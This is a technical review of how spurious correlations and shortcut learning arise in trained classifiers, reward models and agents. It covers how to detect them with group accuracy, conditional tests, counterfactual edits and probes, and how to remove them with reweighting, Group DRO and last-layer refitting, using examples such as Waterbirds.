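# Removing spurious correlations from learned systems with auxiliary signals that track confounders

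## How confounders enter trained systems, and what an auxiliary signal adds

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict a label from an input, such as a diagnosis from a scan or a kind of bird from a photograph. Training favours whatever predicts the label in those examples, including features the designers may not have intended the classifier to use. If most photographs of gulls show the sea, a network can score well by recognising the sea. The background is then a confounder, a factor associated with both the input and the label that makes the input appear more informative about the label than it is. The correlation between background and bird is spurious, meaning that it changes or vanishes when the confounder's link to the label changes. A network that relies on the easily learned background instead of the bird has learned a shortcut.

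*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

Several research communities study this problem under different names, including simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by picking up unrelated cues). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that these communities mostly cite only their own work. The field also lacks an agreed formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*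 (2026). Many of the proposed remedies add an auxiliary signal, which is any information beyond the input and label that tracks the confounder. This signal is usually available during training but not once the system is in use. The idea applies to classifiers and also to reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score another model's outputs.

### Birds on the wrong background

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, built a test case by combining pictures of gulls and warblers with water and land backgrounds. The label Y is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird. The background is the confounder, and the confounder label V is an auxiliary signal that records it for each image. In their correlated training set, 90% of water scenes contain a waterbird and 90% of land scenes contain a landbird.

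A model that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water scores 90% on images like the training set. It scores 50% if bird and background are independent and both kinds of bird are equally common. If only one image in ten pairs a bird with its usual habitat, it scores 10%. The model is the same in all three cases, and only the mix of images changes.

The reason becomes clear when we split the images into groups. Each group contains all the examples with the same label and confounder value, so two types of bird and two backgrounds give four groups.

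| Group | Share at 90% match | Share when independent | Share at 10% match | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Landbird on land | 45% | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 25% | 45% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 25% | 45% | 0% |

Average accuracy changes with each group's share of the test set, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is zero in every column. Researchers report worst-group accuracy because it reveals the shortcut whatever the mix of groups in the test set, as long as the rare groups are present.

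These figures are calculated for an extreme rule, whereas trained networks usually rely partly on the bird and partly on the background. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original Waterbirds dataset, which has 4,795 training images, only 56 of them in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. A conventionally trained network of that period reached 97.3% average accuracy on the usual mix and 60.0% on its worst group. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the confounder, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

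Tuning a method on Waterbirds is easier than on most real problems because the validation set has many examples of the groups that are rare in training. The background matches the bird type in 95% of training images, but the validation and test sets split each type evenly between water and land backgrounds (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). Delzer and Bender argue that real validation data normally carry the same spurious correlation as the training data, and that earlier evaluations therefore overestimated how robust the corrections were in practice.

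### The causal graph and the unconfounded distribution

The graph behind the bird example has three main nodes. An arrow runs from Y to the input X, because the kind of bird determines some of the pixels. Another arrow runs from V to X, because the background determines others. Y and V are joined by a dashed line with a head at each end: they are correlated, but neither causes the other. Swapping the background does not turn a gull into a warbler. The correlation typically comes from some unobserved third variable, such as where the data were collected. (Textbooks on causal inference often reserve "confounder" for that third variable. Here the word means the factor that V labels.)

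Makar and colleagues add a node, $X^*$, for the part of the image that shows the bird. They assume that some function, not known in advance, can recover $X^*$ from the full image. They then consider the family of all distributions obtained by changing $P(V \mid Y)$, how often each background appears with each bird, while the proportion of each bird and the way birds and backgrounds produce pixels stay fixed. The 90%, 50% and 10% mixes all belong to this family.

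One member matters more than the others. The unconfounded distribution, written $P^\circ$, is the hypothetical distribution in which label and confounder are independent:

$$P^\circ(V \mid Y) = P(V).$$

Under $P^\circ$ the background carries no information about the bird, so the best possible predictor uses $X^*$ alone. Any predictor that uses $X^*$ alone also has the same expected error on every mix in the family, because the relation between $X^*$ and Y never changes. The best predictor under $P^\circ$ is therefore also the best of all the predictors whose error stays constant as the match rate changes. This gives "ignore the background" a precise meaning, which is to learn the predictor that is optimal under $P^\circ$ using data from a different distribution. Weighting the training examples can imitate $P^\circ$, as long as no group is empty.

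A model that meets the target can be less accurate on the training mix. Suppose the birds are so distant that no model can identify them from their own pixels more than 85% of the time, and that these errors are unrelated to the background. The background, at 90%, is then the more accurate cue. If each cue is binary, the most accurate rule follows the background whenever the two disagree, so it always gives the same answer as the background alone. Compared with that rule, the best model that uses only the bird is five points less accurate on the training mix, but 35 points more accurate under the unconfounded distribution and 75 points more accurate when the match is reversed. Makar and colleagues concentrate on the case in which the bird alone would be enough for the highest accuracy, but the model learns the shortcut first.

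### Why ordinary training data leave the choice open

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of the problem in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: the object's shape, its location, or a count of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A fully connected network learned to use location. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. The usual held-out test set, drawn at random from the same data, could not have revealed this because all three rules classify those images correctly.

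When a confounder matches the label perfectly, it is logically impossible to tell from the training data alone which of the two a classifier should learn. Suppose every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. A team that wanted a bird classifier and a team that wanted a habitat classifier would then have the same images with the same labels, apart from the class names. No training procedure that sees only those images and labels can serve both teams. Collecting more images of the same kind would not help, because the two teams' datasets would still match.

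When the spurious correlation is imperfect, some examples break it, and enough training on them should teach the model to rely on the bird. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a paper on audio-video generation, tests this in a small simulated causal model. At correlations of 0.95 or less, more training moved the model towards the causal solution. At exactly 1, more training made it rely further on the shortcut. The paper proves that the right solution cannot be identified under perfect confounding, but it claims the graded pattern below that point only for the regime it simulated. The model was also more prone to learn the shortcut when the confounder had more possible values, with error on shifted data rising from 0.003 with two values to 0.13 with eight.

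Sagawa and colleagues' large image network classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly in training, but only 60.0% of its worst group in testing. It had fitted the 56 exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones. Networks can also favor features that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. A background may be more available than a bird, for example, because it fills more of the frame. In synthetic datasets that varied both properties, networks could over-rely on the more available feature even when it was less predictive.

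More data alone is a poor remedy. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systematic biases persist in very large datasets, and that data cannot replace assumptions. Somebody has to specify that the bird is what counts, either through the model's design (a convolutional network would not have relied on the location of the stars) or through further information about the examples.

### Kinds of auxiliary signal

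The most useful signal is an exact confounder label for every training example. With these labels, a researcher can sort the data into groups, measure worst-group accuracy, and estimate how far the training distribution is from the unconfounded one. But these labels have limits. Delzer and Bender reduce continuous confounders such as colour or size to two values, and they treat one confounder at a time although several can be active together. Researchers must also suspect a confounder before they can label it, a limitation Makar and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

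Metadata can also serve as the auxiliary signal. Hospitals routinely record scanner, site, protocol and patient demographics, so in medical imaging the signal is often already available (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*). These metadata identify the confounder exactly when it is the hospital itself, but more coarsely when it is something that varies between hospitals. Metadata can be useful even if they do not name the confounder. *ZIN* (2022) uses whatever extra variables accompany the data to learn how to divide the examples into environments, subsets between which the spurious correlation differs. It looks for the division under which a single classifier fits the separate environments worst, then trains a classifier to perform well across them.

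A confounder proxy is a noisy or indirect measurement of the confounder. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) suggests a review's star rating as a proxy for the sentiment of its text. Adjusting for a proxy removes only part of the confounding, and the rest is called residual confounding. In Pfeuffer and colleagues' simulations, the remaining bias grew smoothly with the noise, from none when the measurement was exact to that of an uncorrected network when it was pure noise. More data did not remove this bias.

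If nobody recorded a signal that tracks the confounder, researchers can try to extract one from the trained model. Just Train Twice treats the examples that a first model gets wrong as likely members of the rare groups. Spectral Relevance Analysis computes a heatmap of the pixels that drove the prediction for each image, then clusters the heatmaps. A cluster centred on a watermark shows that the model uses the watermark as a shortcut. Delzer and Bender found that this clustering worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small, which is when a label is most needed.

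An editor that can change only the confounder is harder to place on this scale because it produces new data, while the other signals describe existing data. Given an image of a gull on water, it makes one of a gull on land. A copy of an input with only the confounder changed is called a counterfactual example. Editing matters most when V is a copy of Y, because it can fill the empty groups, while even a flawless confounder label adds nothing to the labels already available. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the most consistently effective correction was one that trains on counterfactual examples, though Bender had helped develop it. The main difficulty is making the edit. Swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" in a restaurant review is easy, but Veitch and colleagues note that changing a document's sentiment automatically is difficult in general.

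### Three causal situations

An auxiliary signal identifies the factor of concern, V, but does not determine how to treat it, because V can be related to the outcome in more than one way.

In the bird example, the relation is purely spurious. V has no influence on Y, and the two are correlated only because of a common cause or because of how the data were selected. Veitch and colleagues give an example of each using reviews. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing and may also attract more "helpful" votes, so the type of product links a review's sentiment to its helpfulness. Or a dataset may include only films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies have but only excellent horror films do, so genre becomes correlated with rating. Their formal condition is that, given V and the part of the input unaffected by V, the rest of the input provides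 no further information about Y. When this holds, a model that ignores V loses nothing useful under the unconfounded distribution.

V can also have an effect of its own on the outcome. Pfeuffer and colleagues consider the prediction of alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex correlates with misuse through social and behavioural factors, and a network can infer sex from a scan. Trained on scans alone, it assigns a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, even one with no disorder-related changes. Their model of the outcome has separate terms for the two contributions:

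$$E[Y \mid X, V] = \beta_0 + f_X(X) + f_V(V).$$

The first function, $f_X$, is the scan's contribution, and $f_V$ is the direct contribution of sex. Sex does help predict misuse here. The mistake is treating sex's contribution as if it came from the brain, and the natural fix is to give sex its own term.

Finally, V can act on the outcome through X. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may find it more helpful for that reason. Age may change the structure of the brain, and that change may alter the risk of disease. A method that removes everything related to enthusiasm or age from the input will also remove detail that readers valued and tissue changes that matter to a doctor. Whether to remove this pathway depends on the purpose. Pfeuffer and colleagues observe that it may be unwanted bias when the aim is fairness, but causal information in medicine.

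These situations can occur together. Age might affect disease risk both directly and through the brain, and a review's sentiment can be related to its helpfulness both because of the type of product and because enthusiastic reviewers write in more detail. A table of how often each value of Y occurs with each value of V looks the same in all of these situations, so choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues show that different causal structures require different, generally incompatible constraints on a model's predictions, and that imposing the wrong one can leave the dependence on V in place or discard more information than necessary.

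## Testing whether a model relies on a suspected confounder

If a team suspects that its bird classifier relies on the background, the easiest test is to sort a labelled test set into groups and compare accuracy across them. Holding the background fixed gives stronger evidence, and changing it and seeing whether the prediction changes gives the strongest.

### Accuracy by group and on shifted test sets

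With two birds, two backgrounds and equal numbers of each, the accuracies on matching and mismatching images determine the accuracy on every other mix. If a share $m$ of the test images pair a bird with its usual habitat, then

$$\text{Acc}(m) = m\,A_{\text{match}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of images whose background matches the class and 60% of those whose background doesn't. Its overall accuracy is 91.5% when 90% of the images match, 77.5% when 50% do, and 63.5% when 10% do. The slope of accuracy against the share of matching images, 35 points, is a rough measure of how much the classifier relies on the background.

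*When Prompts Interact* (2026), a study of text classifiers, reports a similar slope. It keeps the labels and the confounder values equally common and varies only a parameter α that sets the strength of the link between them. It trains models at α = 0.2 or α = 5 and tests them at the reciprocal value, which reverses the link. The slope is that of a line fitted to performance against log α. A model that performs equally badly at every α also has a slope of zero, so the slope means little without the scores.

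Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, trained a standard network to grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They had added small black patches, imitating camera artefacts, to 90% of the photographs of healthy eyes and 10% of those of diseased eyes. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is roughly the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The network's AUC was 0.92 on images like the training set, 0.82 when patches and disease were independent, and 0.69 when the link was reversed.

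When a researcher has many candidate cues, *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, can screen them quickly. For each cue, it selects the training texts that contain the cue but have a different label from the one that usually accompanies it. If the model predicts the usual label significantly more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, *UNMASK* proceeds to the more demanding step of generating counterfactual examples for that cue.

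A performance gap between groups is only indirect evidence that a model relies on the confounder, because the groups can differ in other ways. For example, waterbirds photographed on land may be half hidden by grass, and then even a classifier that used only the bird's features would do worse on them.

### Holding the confounder fixed

A conditional test compares examples that share the same value of the confounder. If the confounder fully explains the association between a feature and the outcome, that association should disappear among these examples.

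*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests for confounding in AI agents, language models that act in steps and store records of earlier attempts in memory. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, visiting the fridge first has a correlation of 0.62 with success. But agents go to the fridge early in tasks that involve cooling something, and those attempts also tend to succeed. The correlation falls to 0.03 when the type of task is held fixed.

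For continuous variables the study uses the partial correlation between a feature F and an outcome Y given a confounder V:

$$\rho_{FY\cdot V} = \frac{\rho_{FY} - \rho_{FV}\,\rho_{YV}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{FV}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{YV}^2}}.$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect if F and Y were related only through V. If F and Y each had a correlation of 0.78 with V, that product would be about 0.61, and a raw correlation of 0.62 between F and Y would become a partial correlation of 0.03.

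In the study, a correlation counts as spurious only if the partial correlation left after controlling for the suspected confounder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is a weak standard when data are scarce. Nearly half of the study's validated correlations come from 81 logged sessions on a simulated shopping site. If each session counted as one observation, a partial correlation of 0.18 could be indistinguishable from zero.

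### When controlling creates the correlation

Conditioning on the wrong variable can create a correlation between a feature and an outcome that are unrelated. This can happen when the variable is a collider, meaning that both the feature and the outcome cause it.

Suppose an agent makes 400 attempts at a task. In half of them it picks up the object at counter 3, and this has no effect on success. But counter 3 is close by, so those attempts are all short, while the others are all long. The agent's memory keeps any attempt that was short or successful.

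| Picked up at counter 3 | Outcome | Attempts | Kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | 100 | 100 |
| Yes | Failure | 100 | 100 |
| No | Success | 100 | 100 |
| No | Failure | 100 | 0 |

Across all 400 attempts, the success rate is 50% wherever the agent picks up the object. In memory, it is 50% for counter 3 and 100% everywhere else, so picking up the object at counter 3 has a correlation of −0.5 with success. An agent that learned from these records would avoid counter 3 even though it is no worse than anywhere else.

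*The Trap of Trajectory* describes a similar case, where the number of steps is the collider because retrieval favours short attempts. It checks for this by comparing the stored records with a sample that restores the excluded ones, where the correlation should disappear. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) creates the same kind of selection effect in text classification by training only on examples that meet a selection condition. It also separately builds shortcuts from a hidden common cause. Adjusting for a common cause removes a spurious correlation, but adjusting for a collider can create one, so what to hold fixed again depends on how the data arose.

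### Choosing among many auxiliary labels

Real datasets often come with dozens of auxiliary labels, most of them harmless. Zheng and Makar proposed a way to find the ones that matter for shortcut removal. For example, a clinic that photographs retinas might record camera quality and each patient's sex, sugar intake and kidney disease. Camera quality and sex affect the photograph directly. High sugar intake can cause the disease being diagnosed, but it probably changes the retina's appearance only through that disease.

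Their procedure runs two conditional tests on each label $V_i$, holding the other labels $V_{-i}$ fixed:

1. Drop $V_i$ if it is independent of the diagnosis, $Y \perp V_i \mid V_{-i}$.
2. Among the labels left, keep $V_i$ only if the image still carries information about it among patients with the same diagnosis, $X \not\perp V_i \mid Y, V_{-i}$.

The second test would be enough in theory, but independence tests lose power when the variables have many dimensions, and an image has thousands of pixels. So Zheng and Makar train a network on half the data to predict all the remaining labels from the image. They then run the test on the other half, using the network's predictions in place of the image. Because they run many tests, they require a p-value below 0.001.

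The guarantee holds only if the diagnosis, the shortcut variables and the image are related as in the causal graph of the bird example, and no group is empty. The image must not influence any label, as it would if the label were a treatment chosen after a doctor looked at the scan. The network must be able, in principle, to predict the shortcut variables from the image (perfectly, or with a small enough error if they are binary). The method cannot address confounders that nobody recorded.

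In an experiment on bird images, Zheng and Makar planted two shortcuts, the background and black patches, and added ten labels that affected the bird type but not the image. The procedure identified exactly those two shortcuts in all ten simulations. The same tests on raw images found both shortcuts in one simulation and just one in the other nine.

The retinal experiment is weaker evidence. It had only one auxiliary label, so there was nothing to select. When the link was reversed, the corrected model's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the standard network. The paper describes this as vastly better, but the gap is only about one standard error. Both experiments used planted shortcuts, so they don't show how well the selection works on shortcuts that arise naturally.

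### Changing only the suspected feature

The selection procedure identifies labels that could act as shortcuts, but a particular network may ignore some of them. To test whether a network relies on the background, a researcher can compare its predictions for a gull on water and for a counterfactual example with the same gull on land. The researcher chose the new background, so no common cause of bird and background can explain a difference between the predictions.

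The edit must leave the bird unchanged. If the editing tool also blurs the bird's outline, the prediction may change because of the blur. A sensible control is to replace the water with different water, which should disturb the outline just as much.

*The Trap of Trajectory* uses edits to check its conditional tests. In its two simulated environments, it replays each attempt with a chosen variable clamped to one value. For conversations and shopping sessions, a language model rewrites the relevant passage. The pipeline rejects an edit if it changes 15% or more of the text elsewhere or if a second language model flags it as inconsistent. A confounded correlation should persist when the confounder varies and disappear when it is clamped. The study keeps a correlation only when the edits and the conditional test agree. It cannot clamp an unrecorded confounder, so it clamps a proxy and notes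 the remaining uncertainty.

This produced 21,972 validated correlations, which the study inserted into the agents' memories. On ALFWorld, adding the A-Mem memory system to the model Qwen3.6-27B raised its accuracy on clean tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. But the rate at which it reasoned from spurious correlations also rose, from 10.6% to 39.5% for recorded confounders and from 7.3% to 61.8% for unrecorded ones. Part of that rise is due to the design, because the researchers put the misleading records only in memory, where an agent without memory could not see them. The experiment shows that agents will act on such records, but it does not measure how often the records accumulate in ordinary use.

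### Why a readable confounder may still be unused

Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict V from the representation. A successful probe shows that the representation contains V, but the model's prediction may not depend on it, so probing cannot replace the edits. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and the final layer uses only the first. A probe can predict the background perfectly from the second number, yet changing that number never changes the model's prediction.

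Probes can also succeed by memorising. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of language models. They gave each word a random label and subtracted the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property.

Looking for features that accompany the model's predictions has a related weakness, because a feature can accompany predictions without being a reason for them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests for this with a planted feature whose correlation with the positive label is −0.8 in training and about +0.6 in testing. A second feature predicts the label perfectly in both. The model should therefore have learned to ignore the planted feature or count it as evidence against a positive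 label, but a method that relied on correlations in the test data could report it as a reason for positive predictions.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the representation and measuring how the model's predictions change. The original method repeatedly fits a linear probe for the property and deletes the direction the probe used. A control deletes the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) shows how much the control matters. For one linguistic property, the original method cut a language model's accuracy from 57.0% to 17.0%, but deleting random directions cut it to 9.2%, so the first drop is weak evidence that the model relied on the property. With LEACE, a more precise erasure method, removing the property lowered accuracy to 48.2% while random deletion left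 it at 56.5%, which is much better evidence of reliance even though the drop is smaller.

If erasure changes nothing, the model may still be using V in a nonlinear way, because LEACE guarantees only that no linear classifier can recover the erased property. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a small neural network could still recover one erased concept with an AUC of 0.96, although a linear probe did no better than chance.

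Activation patching tests whether a model relies on a property without erasing it. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the researcher copies the part of the representation that encodes the property in one input and inserts it in the same place while the model processes another input. If the output shifts towards the first input's value, the model uses that part of the representation.

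### Three tests for preference data

Spangher and colleagues studied human preferences, for which nobody has a complete list of confounders, so they had to combine several kinds of evidence. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts labelled by real choices, such as upvotes on jokes and acceptances of papers. Some labels could be predicted from how the texts had been collected. In a cartoon-caption contest, the finalists' captions came from the magazine and had curly quotation marks, while the other entries had straight ones or none. A classifier separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.996, which fell to 0.730 after a first round of clean-up.

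The researchers screen each candidate criterion, such as whether a joke has a clear reveal, in three ways. Channel tests check what the criterion measures. One of them scrambles the words, which destroys timing and argument but preserves length and vocabulary. If a supposed measure of comic timing still separates popular from unpopular jokes after scrambling, it must be measuring something else. Path tests check whether the criterion still predicts the label among texts of similar date, length or topic. Finally, a large language model judges whether the criterion reflects the quality of the work or merely how it was captured, selected or presented.

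To check the procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The mark alone predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70. They then wrote two criteria that detected it, one literal and one disguised as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". The AUC of both criteria fell to 0.50 when the researchers compared marked jokes only with other marked jokes, or unmarked jokes only with other unmarked jokes. The AUCs of two genuine criteria barely changed. The scrambling test did not detect the mark, because the criteria depended on its being at the end of the joke and scrambling had moved it.

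Spurious criteria that arose naturally were much harder to catch than planted ones. The statistical tests flagged none of the 112 criteria that the researchers had recorded as genuine, but only six of the 68 recorded as spurious. Identifying the other 62 depended on the language model's judgement. The model classified all nine criteria in the validation run correctly, but that run used planted marks, which are easier to judge than the disputed features of real texts.

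### Deciding whether a feature is legitimate

Even perfect tests would leave someone to decide whether readers were right to prefer longer stories. An intervention can show only that a model relies on length, and a conditional test can show only that length accounts for an apparent preference for detail. Spangher and colleagues accept this limit and write that their final stage "is not a test and cannot be replaced by one".

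Some of the researchers' own decisions about which variables are spurious are debatable. For jokes, the strongest feature on their list is overlap with stock material, but many people would say that a stale joke is worse. For peer review, the list includes a link to a public code repository in the abstract. A reviewer who cares about reproducible research might count that link in the paper's favour, and someone who only wants to forecast which papers a conference will accept has no reason to discard it. The researchers record each decision alongside the test results so that others can challenge it.

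## Rebalancing the training data with confounder labels

If a team has recorded the background of every photograph and decided that it should not influence predictions, the simplest correction is to change how much weight each image gets in training, while keeping the same images and network. Images with rare combinations of bird and background get more weight, and those with common combinations get less, until bird and background are independent in the weighted data.

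### Weights that imitate the unconfounded distribution

Makar and colleagues give each image a weight that depends only on its label y and its confounder value v:

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}.$$

The numerator is the share of the training data the group would have if label and confounder were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. An example is a set of 1,000 images with equal numbers of each bird and each background, where bird and background match in 90% of the images.

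| Group | Images | Weight of each image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.556 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.556 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |

The proof that this works is short. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A model's average loss within a group, $R_{y,v}$, stays the same when the mix of groups changes, so

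$$\sum_{y,v} P(y,v)\,u(y,v)\,R_{y,v} = \sum_{y,v} P(y)\,P(v)\,R_{y,v}.$$

The right-hand side is the model's expected loss under the unconfounded distribution.

The weights also change which model scores highest. A model that uses only the background gets 100 images wrong, each with a weight of 5, so its weighted accuracy is 50% instead of 90%. The model described earlier, which recognises 85% of birds from their own pixels, still scores 85%.

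The price is variance, because much of the result now depends on a few images. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

If losses vary equally within every group, a weighted average over the 1,000 images is as noisy as a plain average over 360. When both bird types are equally common and both backgrounds are too, the formula for this effective sample size simplifies to $4m(1-m)n$, where $m$ is the share of the $n$ images whose background matches the bird. For 1,000 images, it gives 190 at a 95% match and 40 at 99%. The original Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images and an effective sample size of about 1,190.

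The method fails when a group is empty. If all 1,000 images match, the formula gives each one the same weight, 0.5, which changes nothing, and the background rule still scores 100%. Half of the unconfounded distribution consists of mismatched images, and reweighting can't add images that are missing from the data. Almost empty groups are nearly as bad. If each mismatched group had only one image, that image would have a weight of 250, a quarter of the total.

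### Why a large network can ignore the weights

Once the network classifies a rare example correctly and with near certainty, its loss on that example is almost zero, so giving the example five times the weight has little effect on training. The conventionally trained Waterbirds network described earlier had reached this point. It fitted every training group almost perfectly but still did badly on its worst test group.

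A network can do this by using the background for the 900 matching images and memorising the 100 exceptions, perhaps from incidental details of each photograph. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed a linear model and found a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. When they made image networks much larger than needed to fit the training data perfectly, average test error fell, but error on the rare groups could rise. Giving the rare groups more weight did not prevent this.

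Discarding images from the common groups worked. In our example, keeping 50 images from each group leaves 200. The background rule misclassifies 100 of them, so a network that used it would have to memorise half its data. Discarding leaves fewer images than the weighted set's effective sample size of 360, but it removes the shortcut's advantage.

Weighting can still help deep networks, although the evidence from Makar and colleagues is mixed. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays on a sample where 90% of the women and 10% of the men had the disease. On test data without this link between sex and disease, the AUC was 0.62 for the ordinary network, 0.69 with weights, and 0.75 with weights plus a penalty on dependence between the representation and sex. The gain from weights alone is only about one standard error. The weighted network also beat the ordinary one on the original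 mix, 0.86 to 0.71, where relying on sex should have been an advantage, so something other than shortcut removal probably contributed to the gain.

### Group DRO

The weights $u(y,v)$ depend on how rare a group is, not on how badly the model does on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training according to each group's loss. Its objective is to make the highest group loss as low as possible:

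$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(\theta) \mid \text{group } g\right],$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. A typical implementation gives each group a weight $q_g$, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group on a batch of training examples.
2. Multiply each $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_g)$, where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
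3. Update the network to reduce $\sum_g q_g \ell_g$.

With a step size of 0.1, a group whose loss is one unit higher than another's gains about 10% in weight relative to that group at each step. If the gap persisted for 20 steps, the group's relative weight would be 7.4 times as large. Group DRO needs a target label and a confounder label for every training example, but it doesn't need the confounder label once the model is deployed.

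Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights, because a network that fits every group perfectly has no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with stronger regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalised large parameters far more heavily than usual or stopped training early. These are their worst-group test accuracies from 2019:

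| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | Celebrity hair colour, ordinary | Celebrity hair colour, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong parameter penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made the ordinary network less accurate on its rarest groups. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and its training favoured average accuracy over accuracy on those groups. Group DRO does not allow that trade-off, and its average accuracy was at most about three points below that of ordinary training with the same regularisation. The right kind of regularisation depended on the task. For a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another, the parameter penalty didn't help, but early stopping with Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on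 the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

Models also generalise less well on small groups. On Waterbirds, even with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. A refinement adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, so that training pushes the loss lower on small groups.

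### Refitting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) avoids retraining the whole network. Its premise is that an ordinary network usually learns to represent the bird as well as the background, and that the fault lies in how the last layer combines them. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the method, and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) sets out the procedure:

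1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take a small dataset with equal numbers from each group and compute the network's representation of each example.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from these representations, and use it as the new last layer.

Suppose the representation consists of one number for the bird and one for the background. The original last layer relied on the background because it predicted the bird correctly 90% of the time. In the balanced set it does so only half the time, so using it doesn't improve the regression's predictions.

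Only the small set needs confounder labels. The two smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so taking 133 from each of the four groups gives a balanced set of 532. Group DRO needs labels for all 4,795 training images. Kirichenko reports that the refit takes minutes on one graphics processor for large networks trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs.

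DFR's accuracy depends on which small set it refits on. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for many methods, including a version of DFR that refits on a balanced subset of the training images. This version's worst-group accuracy is close to Group DRO's on Waterbirds (90.2% against 90.6%) but much lower on celebrity hair colour (80.7% against 89.3%). One possible reason is that the network has already memorised the rare training images, so their representations look easier to classify than those of new images.

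Refitting the last layer also cannot recover information that the network discarded in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that this sometimes happens to important attributes. They refitted a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

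### Reweighting when some labels are wrong

Wrong labels especially harm methods that emphasise rare or difficult examples. In the 1,000-image example, one mislabelled image in a rare group counts as much as nine in a common one. Mislabelled images also keep a high loss unless the network memorises them, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%.

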